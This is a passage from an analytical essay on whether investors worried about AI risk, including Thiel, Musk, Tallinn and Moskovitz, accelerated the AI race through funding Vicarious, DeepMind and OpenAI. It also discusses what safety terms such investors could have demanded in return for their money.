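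When someone posted the Series A news on LessWrong in 2012, as *[LINK] Strong AI Startup Raises $15M*, a reader asked how Thiel reconciled the investment with his support for the Singularity Institute. Other commenters, all strangers to Thiel, guessed that he didn't, that he thought AGI was far off, or that the institute was his hedge. One suggested that he trusted himself to see when things were getting risky and that a share would give him leverage. Thiel's own statement for the announcement was about computers that would perceive, imagine and reason like people, and did not mention any danger.

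Moskovitz was in the best position to raise the subject, because he joined the board with the Series A, but he did not believe in the danger then. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, recorded in October 2025, he said he had begun his giving in circles close to the effective altruism community, where AI risk was a major concern, and had dismissed it as "sci-fi". He had assumed that developers would keep a powerful AI off the internet and switch it off if there was a problem. He now thinks this was "so dumb", since the first thing developers do with a new system is connect it to the internet. By the time of the interview he was an observer on Anthropic's board, and he said he still did not feel he had resolved the tension in funding laboratories that might create dangerous capabilities.

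Tuna came closest to giving a safety reason for the investment. In 2012 she said it was "essential that the right people bring this technology into the world". She said the founders shared her mission to help humanity thrive, but did not otherwise explain what made them the right people.

### Safety terms and board seats

There is no public record of an investor asking Vicarious for a safety review, a veto over research or a promise to stop under certain conditions. The shareholders' agreements are private, so it is unclear what information Musk or Thiel could demand. When Knowledge at Wharton asked Phoenix what impact his investors had on the company and whether they gave strategic advice, he said he'd had "great conversations" with all of them and had learned from their stories of building companies. He did not mention any of them pressing him about risk.

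Investors had considerable power on Vicarious's board. Forge lists six directors: the two founders, Moskovitz, and one each from Felicis, Khosla's firm and ABB. The outsiders could outvote the founders four to two, whereas DeepMind's founders had held half the seats. Neither Musk nor Founders Fund has a director on the list. By the later rounds, most of the outside directors came from venture capital firms or a robot manufacturer, and they had good reason to ask when the company would have something to sell.

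The founders took the unusual step of making Vicarious a flexible purpose corporation, a Californian legal form that lets a company pursue a social aim as well as profit. Phoenix said the company's purpose was to spread the technology's benefits broadly, and that the board and shareholders would hold it to this. The commitment was about who would benefit from AGI, and a shareholder probably could not have used it to stop a risky experiment.

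Phoenix did not share Musk's sense of urgency. When Knowledge at Wharton asked about Musk's warnings, he called Musk "a really long-term thinker" for whom a colony on Mars was a near-term goal. He said most people should not spend much time worrying about robots taking over when no robot could yet make a sandwich. He was much more expansive about the benefits, saying in Freethink's *Meet the startup developing human-level artificial intelligence* that human-level AI could help to cure cancer or invent fusion power "in hours or days". Freethink described his team as mindful of the risks.

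These two positions are hard to reconcile, because a machine that could solve fusion in days would be powerful enough to be dangerous, however long it took to arrive. Unlike Hassabis, Phoenix publicly played down the danger. Musk invested in both men's companies, so he evidently did not require a founder to agree with him about the risk.

### From human-level AI to packing boxes

In its early years Vicarious did research and sold nothing. George said in 2012 that products were several years away. Phoenix told Mangalindan (*In development*, 2015) that robots with the company's software might one day clean up the Fukushima reactor, treat Ebola patients or build infrastructure on Mars. Phoenix expected the search for AGI to yield useful products along the way, which he called its "exhaust". High reported a staff of 30 in 2016.

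By 2017 the company was concentrating on robots, though it had also published a program that played the Atari game Breakout, four years after DeepMind showed investors one of its own. The Vicarious program learned causes and effects within the game, such as what happens when the ball hits something, so it could cope with layout changes without retraining. Phoenix had a sensible commercial argument for robots. Motors and sensors were cheap, but programmers had to specify every movement of a robot's arm, and the instructions failed if someone moved an object a few inches. A program that could recognise objects and adjust would let factories use robots for assembly and packaging. He started with factories and warehouses because they were far more predictable than homes.

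Sceptics complained to Axios that Vicarious had published little and released no products after years of secretive research. Phoenix replied that it had always planned to build commercial products and that the $50 million Series C would be enough to get there. If Forge's figures are right, Vicarious later needed more than $100 million more. It became what DCVC, a venture firm that first invested in 2014, calls a robots-as-a-service provider. Its robots stacked pallets and picked and packed goods in warehouses, and its customers included the postal-equipment company Pitney Bowes. Vicarious still called AGI the "finish line" on its website, with industrial robots as the first step.

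Selling something seems to have made it harder for Vicarious to raise money. Moskovitz recalled in an online comment that Vicarious was "a pure lab for most of its life" and that investors valued it less once it had a small income from robotics. Before that, he said, raising a round had taken someone excited about the story and some smaller technical milestones. Investors could imagine almost any future for a lab without revenue, but once it had some, they could compare it with other robotics companies. Forge's share prices for Vicarious fit this account only loosely. They roughly doubled from $3.57 in 2012 to $7.32 in 2014, then rose only to $7.62 by 2017, around when the company began preparing its first robot product.

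### The sale

Intrinsic, a robotics software company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, bought Vicarious in April 2022. The companies did not disclose the price, according to ChannelE2E's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robots-as-a-Service Company Vicarious* (2022). Phoenix and most of the team joined Intrinsic. George and a smaller group went to DeepMind, according to IoT World Today's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robotic Software Company*.

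Because the price isn't public, outsiders can't tell how much Musk and Thiel made or lost. Under the terms Forge lists, investors could either get their money back first or take a share of the price in proportion to their holdings, whichever was worth more. At $200 million, for example, investors would have received the whole price, about 76 cents for each dollar they had put in. Someone who bought shares at $7.32 in 2014 would have made a profit only if Alphabet paid more than about $445 million. Even at that price, the return over eight years would have been poor compared with the fourfold gain Musk made on DeepMind in under two.

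Vicarious had the same goal as DeepMind and several of the same backers, but it had little effect on the race to build AGI. The laboratories that came to lead the race used deep learning with ever more data and computing power, the approach George had argued against. *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* (George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli, 2020) still argued that the way forward was to find the brain's built-in assumptions. That year OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that learned to do many tasks from an enormous amount of text. George may still be right about what deep learning lacks. But because Vicarious took a different approach, its shareholders would have learned little from it about how close the leading laboratories were to AGI. The charge that worried investors sped up the race is also much weaker for Vicarious than for DeepMind.

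Vicarious's people and technology ended up with Google, the company Musk had tried to keep away from DeepMind, without Vicarious needing to succeed. In March 2026, Ticong, Ekpotu and Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Google Brings Robotics Startup Intrinsic In-House to Boost AI* that Alphabet was moving Intrinsic into Google to work with DeepMind on robots for factories and logistics.

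## Whether the investments sped up the AI race

Critics of the worried investors argue that their money set off a chain of events. In their account, Thiel's firm funded DeepMind at the start, and DeepMind's progress alarmed Musk and attracted Google. Google's purchase of DeepMind drove Musk to help found OpenAI, which released ChatGPT and started a race among all the large technology companies. Metz and colleagues give much the same account in their investigation, subtitled "How the artificial intelligence fuse was lit". They write that Musk built his own laboratory because he thought Page was dead wrong about AI and was angry at losing DeepMind.

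In 2025 a critic within the AI-safety movement made the charge more bluntly, mainly against the OpenAI researchers who left to found Anthropic. The critic called them "moderate accelerationists" who had sped AI up while giving flawed reasons for thinking this made it safer. The critic saw the same pattern at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Founders who talk about the danger attract worried engineers and early investors, then come to depend on a big technology company's computers. Their backers lose trust in them and support a new company. The first example was DeepMind, with Thiel's money and Tallinn's 1 per cent. The critic admitted that the case was one-sided, and only guessed that OpenAI had brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

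The investors are to blame for speeding up the AI race only if DeepMind needed their money, OpenAI would not have existed without DeepMind, and OpenAI made powerful AI arrive sooner.

### Whether DeepMind needed the money

Founders Fund's 2010 investment in DeepMind probably did speed up the AI race. Mallaby thinks no other capital was available, and the founders had resorted to pitching to David Gammon's children. Without Founders Fund, they might have run a much smaller company on Gammon's money, or gone back to university research and tried again later.

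Geoffrey Hinton's 2012 auction gives some idea of how long they would have had to wait. That autumn, he and his two students described a program that recognised flowers, dogs and cars with an accuracy that surprised other scientists. It caught the attention of Yu Kai, who had met Hinton at a conference and had recently joined Baidu, and the company offered Hinton and his students $12 million to join. Hinton turned the offer down, but he realised he had no idea what the three of them were worth and decided to hold an auction.

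Drawing on documents, Metz and colleagues report that Microsoft quit the bidding when the price passed $30 million, came back at $37 million and quit again. Google and Baidu then pushed the price to $44 million. The bids were still rising when Hinton and his students stopped the auction, because they wanted to work for Google.

Baidu's opening offer for three people was about five times what Founders Fund had paid for nearly half of DeepMind two years earlier. The bidders were responding to a university paper that none of Thiel, Musk or Tallinn had funded, so the contest for AI researchers would very likely have begun in 2012 even if DeepMind had never existed. Given that contest, founders who could not raise money for AGI in 2010 could probably have raised it in 2013. If so, Founders Fund brought DeepMind forward by two or three years at most.

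That may understate the effect of the money, because it let DeepMind hire before salaries rose. A company started in 2013 would have competed with Google and Facebook for every researcher and might never have gathered fifty of them in one place. But most of those people would then have worked at Google, Facebook or universities, and it is not obvious that the field as a whole would have moved much more slowly.

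The case against the later investors is weaker. When Founders Fund went back on its $10 million commitment in 2013, DeepMind found other money, though only just in time. If DeepMind had failed, Google and Facebook, both interested since the end of 2012, would probably have hired its staff or bought it cheaply. So Musk's and Tallinn's money may have affected the terms of the sale more than the speed of the research, because a bankrupt DeepMind could hardly have turned down Facebook's higher offer or insisted on an ethics board.

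### How OpenAI began

The emails released in Musk's lawsuit and by OpenAI itself, collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, are the best evidence on what started OpenAI. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator (YC), wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI. He thought "almost definitely not", and said that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, with a non-profit holding the technology for the world. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

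On 24 June Altman sent Musk a plan to start the laboratory with seven to ten researchers and have five people govern it: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, who was then on Vicarious's board. Musk answered, "Agree on all."

These dates cast doubt on Musk's own account. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports his testimony that OpenAI exists because Page called him a "specieist" in a conversation he dated to 2015. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he testified that when he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, Page said that would be fine as long as AI survived. But if they argued at Musk's birthday party that July, as Metz and colleagues report, Musk had already agreed to Altman's plan. He has also called the insult "the last straw",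 which fits the emails better. If Isaacson is right that they argued in 2013, the argument could have been a real cause, but Musk did nothing about a new laboratory until Altman wrote to him.

The dates also weaken Mallaby's claim that Musk and Reid Hoffman used what they heard at DeepMind's safety board to double-cross Hassabis. The board met on 14 August, seven weeks after Musk had agreed to help start a rival, so the meeting can't have given him the idea. But the timing makes his behaviour look worse, since he hosted the meeting after making that agreement.

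DeepMind's own contribution is harder to judge. Altman's first email named Google, not DeepMind, and he could have written the same email if DeepMind had never existed. Musk testified that Google then had all the money, all the computers and all the talent, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Some of that talent had come with DeepMind, but Hinton's group had come through the auction, and Google had plenty of researchers of its own.

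If Thiel's firm had not invested in DeepMind, Musk might not have met Hassabis at the firm's conference in 2012, and he might have taken less interest when Altman wrote to him. But by 2015 he had also read Bostrom's book, and he had known Page for more than a decade. His $5 million stake matters less here than Hassabis's earlier warning.

Altman had his own connection to DeepMind through Thiel, whose firm had been the laboratory's largest shareholder until the previous year. In his June email, Altman mentioned that Thiel was a part-time partner at YC and by then "very involved". Altman could easily have learned from him how strong DeepMind was, but the emails from that summer do not record any such conversation, and Altman hardly needed inside information to see that Google was ahead.

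Musk's most obvious contribution was confidence. When Greg Brockman, another founder, drafted an announcement in November, Musk said that $100 million would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He told the others to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. He eventually gave about $38 million, less than 4 per cent of the sum announced, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The promise probably helped more than the money, since researchers were deciding whether to leave secure jobs for a laboratory that did not exist yet.

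On 11 December, the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" to kill it, and that its people were cornering researchers at NIPS, a large AI conference. He asked Musk if he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, and Musk offered to phone anyone who was wavering. That day Ilya Sutskever, one of the two students in Hinton's auction, promised to join. OpenAI soon raised the founding staff's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million a year, so OpenAI was joining a bidding war that others had started.

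In emails the following February, Musk wrote as if he were in a race. He thought it likely that DeepMind's chance of success would pass 10 per cent within two or three years, though perhaps not 50 per cent. He told colleagues it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors" and wanted a significant result in six to nine months. Overestimating competitors is sensible for most businesses, but if every AI laboratory does it, they will all move faster than the facts warrant and give one another more reason to hurry.

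Musk had also heard the main objection to his plan. On 2 January 2016 someone whose name is redacted in the published email told him that sharing AI research openly would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. Musk forwarded the email, and Sutskever answered that the objection applied if AI suddenly became very powerful and a safe version was harder to build than an unsafe one. He therefore thought OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building powerful AI, but that sharing everything was right for now because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup." Ten years later Musk told the court that he had wanted the opposite of Google, "an open-source non-profit".

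### Musk's departure and his lawsuit

OpenAI soon found that it needed far more money. In July 2017 Sutskever expected hardware spending to grow exponentially each year, though he believed AGI might need less than $10 billion of hardware in total. That autumn the founders agreed that they should set up a for-profit company. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted most of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. OpenAI also says that he withheld funding during the talks and that Hoffman covered salaries.

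Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that they shared his fear of Hassabis creating a dictatorship with AGI, but that they would not give any one person, including Musk, absolute control of OpenAI. According to *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, Musk called their email "the final straw" and told them to do something on their own or continue as a non-profit. Early in 2018 he forwarded an email proposing that Tesla become OpenAI's "cash cow". He left soon afterwards, saying that Google and DeepMind needed a relevant competitor and that he would build it himself. OpenAI is his opponent in court and has reason to tell the story this way, but much of it is based on his own emails. In December 2018 he wrote to his former colleagues that humanity's future was unfortunately "in the hands of Demis", according to an email listed by Tech Emails.

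Musk's exit from OpenAI may have sped up the AI race as much as his arrival had. OpenAI suddenly needed a new source of money, and in 2019 Altman got it from Microsoft, which also had the data centres to train much larger programs. Musk's exit left OpenAI with little choice but to partner with a giant technology company, the kind of company he had wanted to keep AGI away from.

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a business for their own benefit. On 18 May 2026 nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late. The deadlines for his claims had passed between August 2021 and August 2022, but he said he had understood the full extent of the change only in 2023. The judge adopted the verdict. Reports differ on how much he sought. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"*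 (2026) gives a figure of up to $134 billion, and The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* gives $150 billion.

Because the claims were filed too late, nobody ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. Musk said he would appeal. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal commentary covering events up to August 2026, he had not yet filed a notice of appeal, and the court had not issued the separate final judgment he needed first. His claims that OpenAI and Microsoft restrict competition were still open, and a mediator was trying to settle the whole case. The judge doubted those claims because there was "fierce competition" in AI.

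OpenAI's legal defence is more useful than the verdict for judging whether the investments sped up the AI race. Its lawyers argued that it had to restructure to compete in an expensive race with Google DeepMind. Altman and Musk had set up OpenAI so that Google would not be the first to build advanced AI, and it became a commercial company to keep up with Google.

### Whether OpenAI made powerful AI arrive sooner

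The journalist Karen Hao, who has written a history of OpenAI, gives the best evidence that the investments sped up the race. OpenAI made its language model GPT-3 available in June 2020, and researchers elsewhere wanted to build something similar. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, proposed that his division pool its computers to train one giant model, but Google's leaders did not agree until ChatGPT frightened them. Facebook's leaders also turned their researchers down. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China would have got $1 billion for such a project without a clear idea of what it was for. If all this is right, several companies had the people and the money to build something like ChatGPT but were not going to do it soon.

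DeepMind, which Thiel, Musk and Tallinn had funded, was not setting the pace either. It was learning from OpenAI, which Musk had set up to compete with it. Geoffrey Irving, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, brought a memo in favor of ever larger language models, but DeepMind was convinced to put more into them only after seeing GPT-3.

The usual reply is that OpenAI depended on Google's ideas. OpenAI's models use the transformer, a type of neural network that compares all the words in a passage with one another at once and so runs efficiently on many chips. Researchers at Google, mainly in its Google Brain group rather than DeepMind, published the design in 2017. By 2021 Google had also shown its own chatbot, LaMDA, but had not released it to the public. Google thus had most of what it needed to release such a program, and somebody would have done so eventually. OpenAI seems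 to have brought forward heavy spending and public release more than the underlying knowledge.

DeepMind's direct influence was mostly through its example. Some 200 million people watched AlphaGo win at Go in 2016, ten years earlier than researchers had expected, and raising money for AI was much easier afterwards. But AlphaGo's methods were not the ones that made ChatGPT possible. OpenAI also spent its early years on games and robots, which may well have delayed its work on language.

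Some people who worked at OpenAI have argued that going faster early on was safer. If nobody trains large models while chips keep improving, the first company to try can make a sudden, enormous jump, leaving little time to adapt. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who worked there, thinks in hindsight that this effect was real and probably outweighed the extra safety research that a slower pace would have allowed. Critics answer that spending on AI led chipmakers to produce more chips, which increased the stock of hardware it was supposed to use up. I doubt that anyone can settle this from the record, but the argument is a defense only for investors who meant to speed AI up, and Tallinn, for one, said he was trying not to.

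The size of the effect depends heavily on how far OpenAI brought powerful AI forward. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that DeepMind would not have got going without Founders Fund, a 40 per cent chance that OpenAI would not have started without DeepMind, and that OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by three years. The expected effect of the 2010 investment is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 3 = 0.6 years, or about seven months. If OpenAI's effect was only one year, the result falls to about ten weeks. These probabilities are invented, and the second should be much lower if Altman would have gone ahead regardless. Even so, a few months is a large effect for a $2.3 million investment, and it would be a serious harm if Tallinn's estimates of the danger are right.

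### Early safety research

Defenders of the investments can point out that people who feared AI also gave safety research a place inside the laboratories from the beginning. Altman's June 2015 plan made safety a "first-class requirement", and that November he proposed that OpenAI's bylaws require the board's consent before releasing any technology that might endanger humanity. Google agreed to the conditions that DeepMind's founders set. Researchers at such laboratories could study dangerous behaviour in the newest systems, which most universities could not afford to build.

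DeepMind's safety research was the founders' doing more than the investors', and it sometimes made AI more useful. In June 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Legg and Dario Amodei, published a method for training a program on people's judgements of which of two attempts at a task was better. They wanted to teach programs goals that are hard to write down, which is a central problem in AI safety. OpenAI later used the method to make its language models follow instructions, and this was a large part of how programs that continue text became products people would pay for. A worried investor who funds such safety work can't assume that it will slow AI development.

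### The trouble with displacement

Tallinn's displacement argument is strongest when companies can easily raise money elsewhere. He has argued online that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising funds, and that in most possible versions of 2021, Anthropic would have had venture capital from the start, perhaps at a better price. He conceded that the names of investors worried about AI may have helped it recruit. If he is right, his investment did almost nothing to speed up the AI race. But a company that can easily replace an investor does not need to accept his conditions.

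The table shows this for a hypothetical laboratory that wants $10 million. A worried investor offers $3 million, and the amount available from indifferent investors varies.

| Other money available | Raised with the worried investor | Raised without him | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 million | $10 million | $0 |
| $8 million | $10 million | $8 million | $2 million |
| $5 million | $8 million | $5 million | $3 million |

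The last column shows the extra money the laboratory can spend because he invested, which roughly measures how much he speeds it up. The laboratory would lose that money if he withdrew, so the column also measures his bargaining power, which rises with the speed he adds.

DeepMind's 2010 round was a more extreme case of the bottom row. Founders Fund had about as much leverage over the laboratory as an investor can have, and its money made the laboratory possible. Its only known request was that DeepMind move to California, and it gave way on that. The investment therefore had its full effect in speeding up DeepMind's work and secured no safeguards in return.

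Tallinn's later rounds were closer to the top row, since he added little speed and had little leverage. The Series C was briefly an exception because DeepMind was nearly out of cash and any investor's money counted, but Tallinn owned about 1 per cent of the company and had little to threaten DeepMind with. Founders Fund could withhold far more money, and did, but it made no demands about safety.

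The table considers one investor at a time, which can mislead when several investors reason the same way. Suppose a laboratory wants to raise $10 million, five worried investors each offer $2 million, and indifferent investors have $8 million. Each of the five can truthfully say that the round would be full without him, but if all five stayed out, the laboratory would be $2 million short. Tallinn has conceded that the criticism of his investments is fair if one considers the policy of everyone in his position and not just his own choice. Such a group does exist, since Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute invested in much the same way.

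Taking another investor's place also helps only if the worried investor later acts differently than the other would have. Thiel's firm is not reported to have objected when Google bought DeepMind, and any ordinary fund would not have objected either.

### Ways out of the dilemma

An investor who speeds up AI development can still do more good than harm by getting safety commitments in return. In 2010 Founders Fund could have asked DeepMind for outside review of risky experiments, or for a rule that any buyer of the company must accept binding safety terms. DeepMind's founders already believed AI could be dangerous and might have agreed readily. An investor would have to ask for such terms before paying, because he has less leverage afterward, and the terms would have to survive a sale.

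He can also buy shares from an existing owner. The money then goes to the seller rather than the laboratory, and the votes pass from an indifferent owner to a worried one. This comes closest to pure displacement, although a ready buyer for old shares still makes new ones easier to sell. Most private companies can also block such transfers. He could not have done it in 2010, when DeepMind had hardly any shareholders to buy from, but Musk or Tallinn might have tried it later.

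Some founders will accept a worse offer from an investor they trust, which gives him influence even when other funding is available. Tallinn thinks Amodei and his colleagues did not want venture capital's profit motive to play a big part in Anthropic's early strategy. If so, an investor worried about AI could have asked for something in return for funding them without that pressure. But founders like these already agree with him, so he gains most by getting their promises in writing, in case they or their successors change their minds.

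Safeguards at DeepMind would not have bound anyone else. Even if Founders Fund had got every one it could have asked for, Altman would still have been free to write to Musk in May 2015, and he started from the belief that somebody would build AI anyway.
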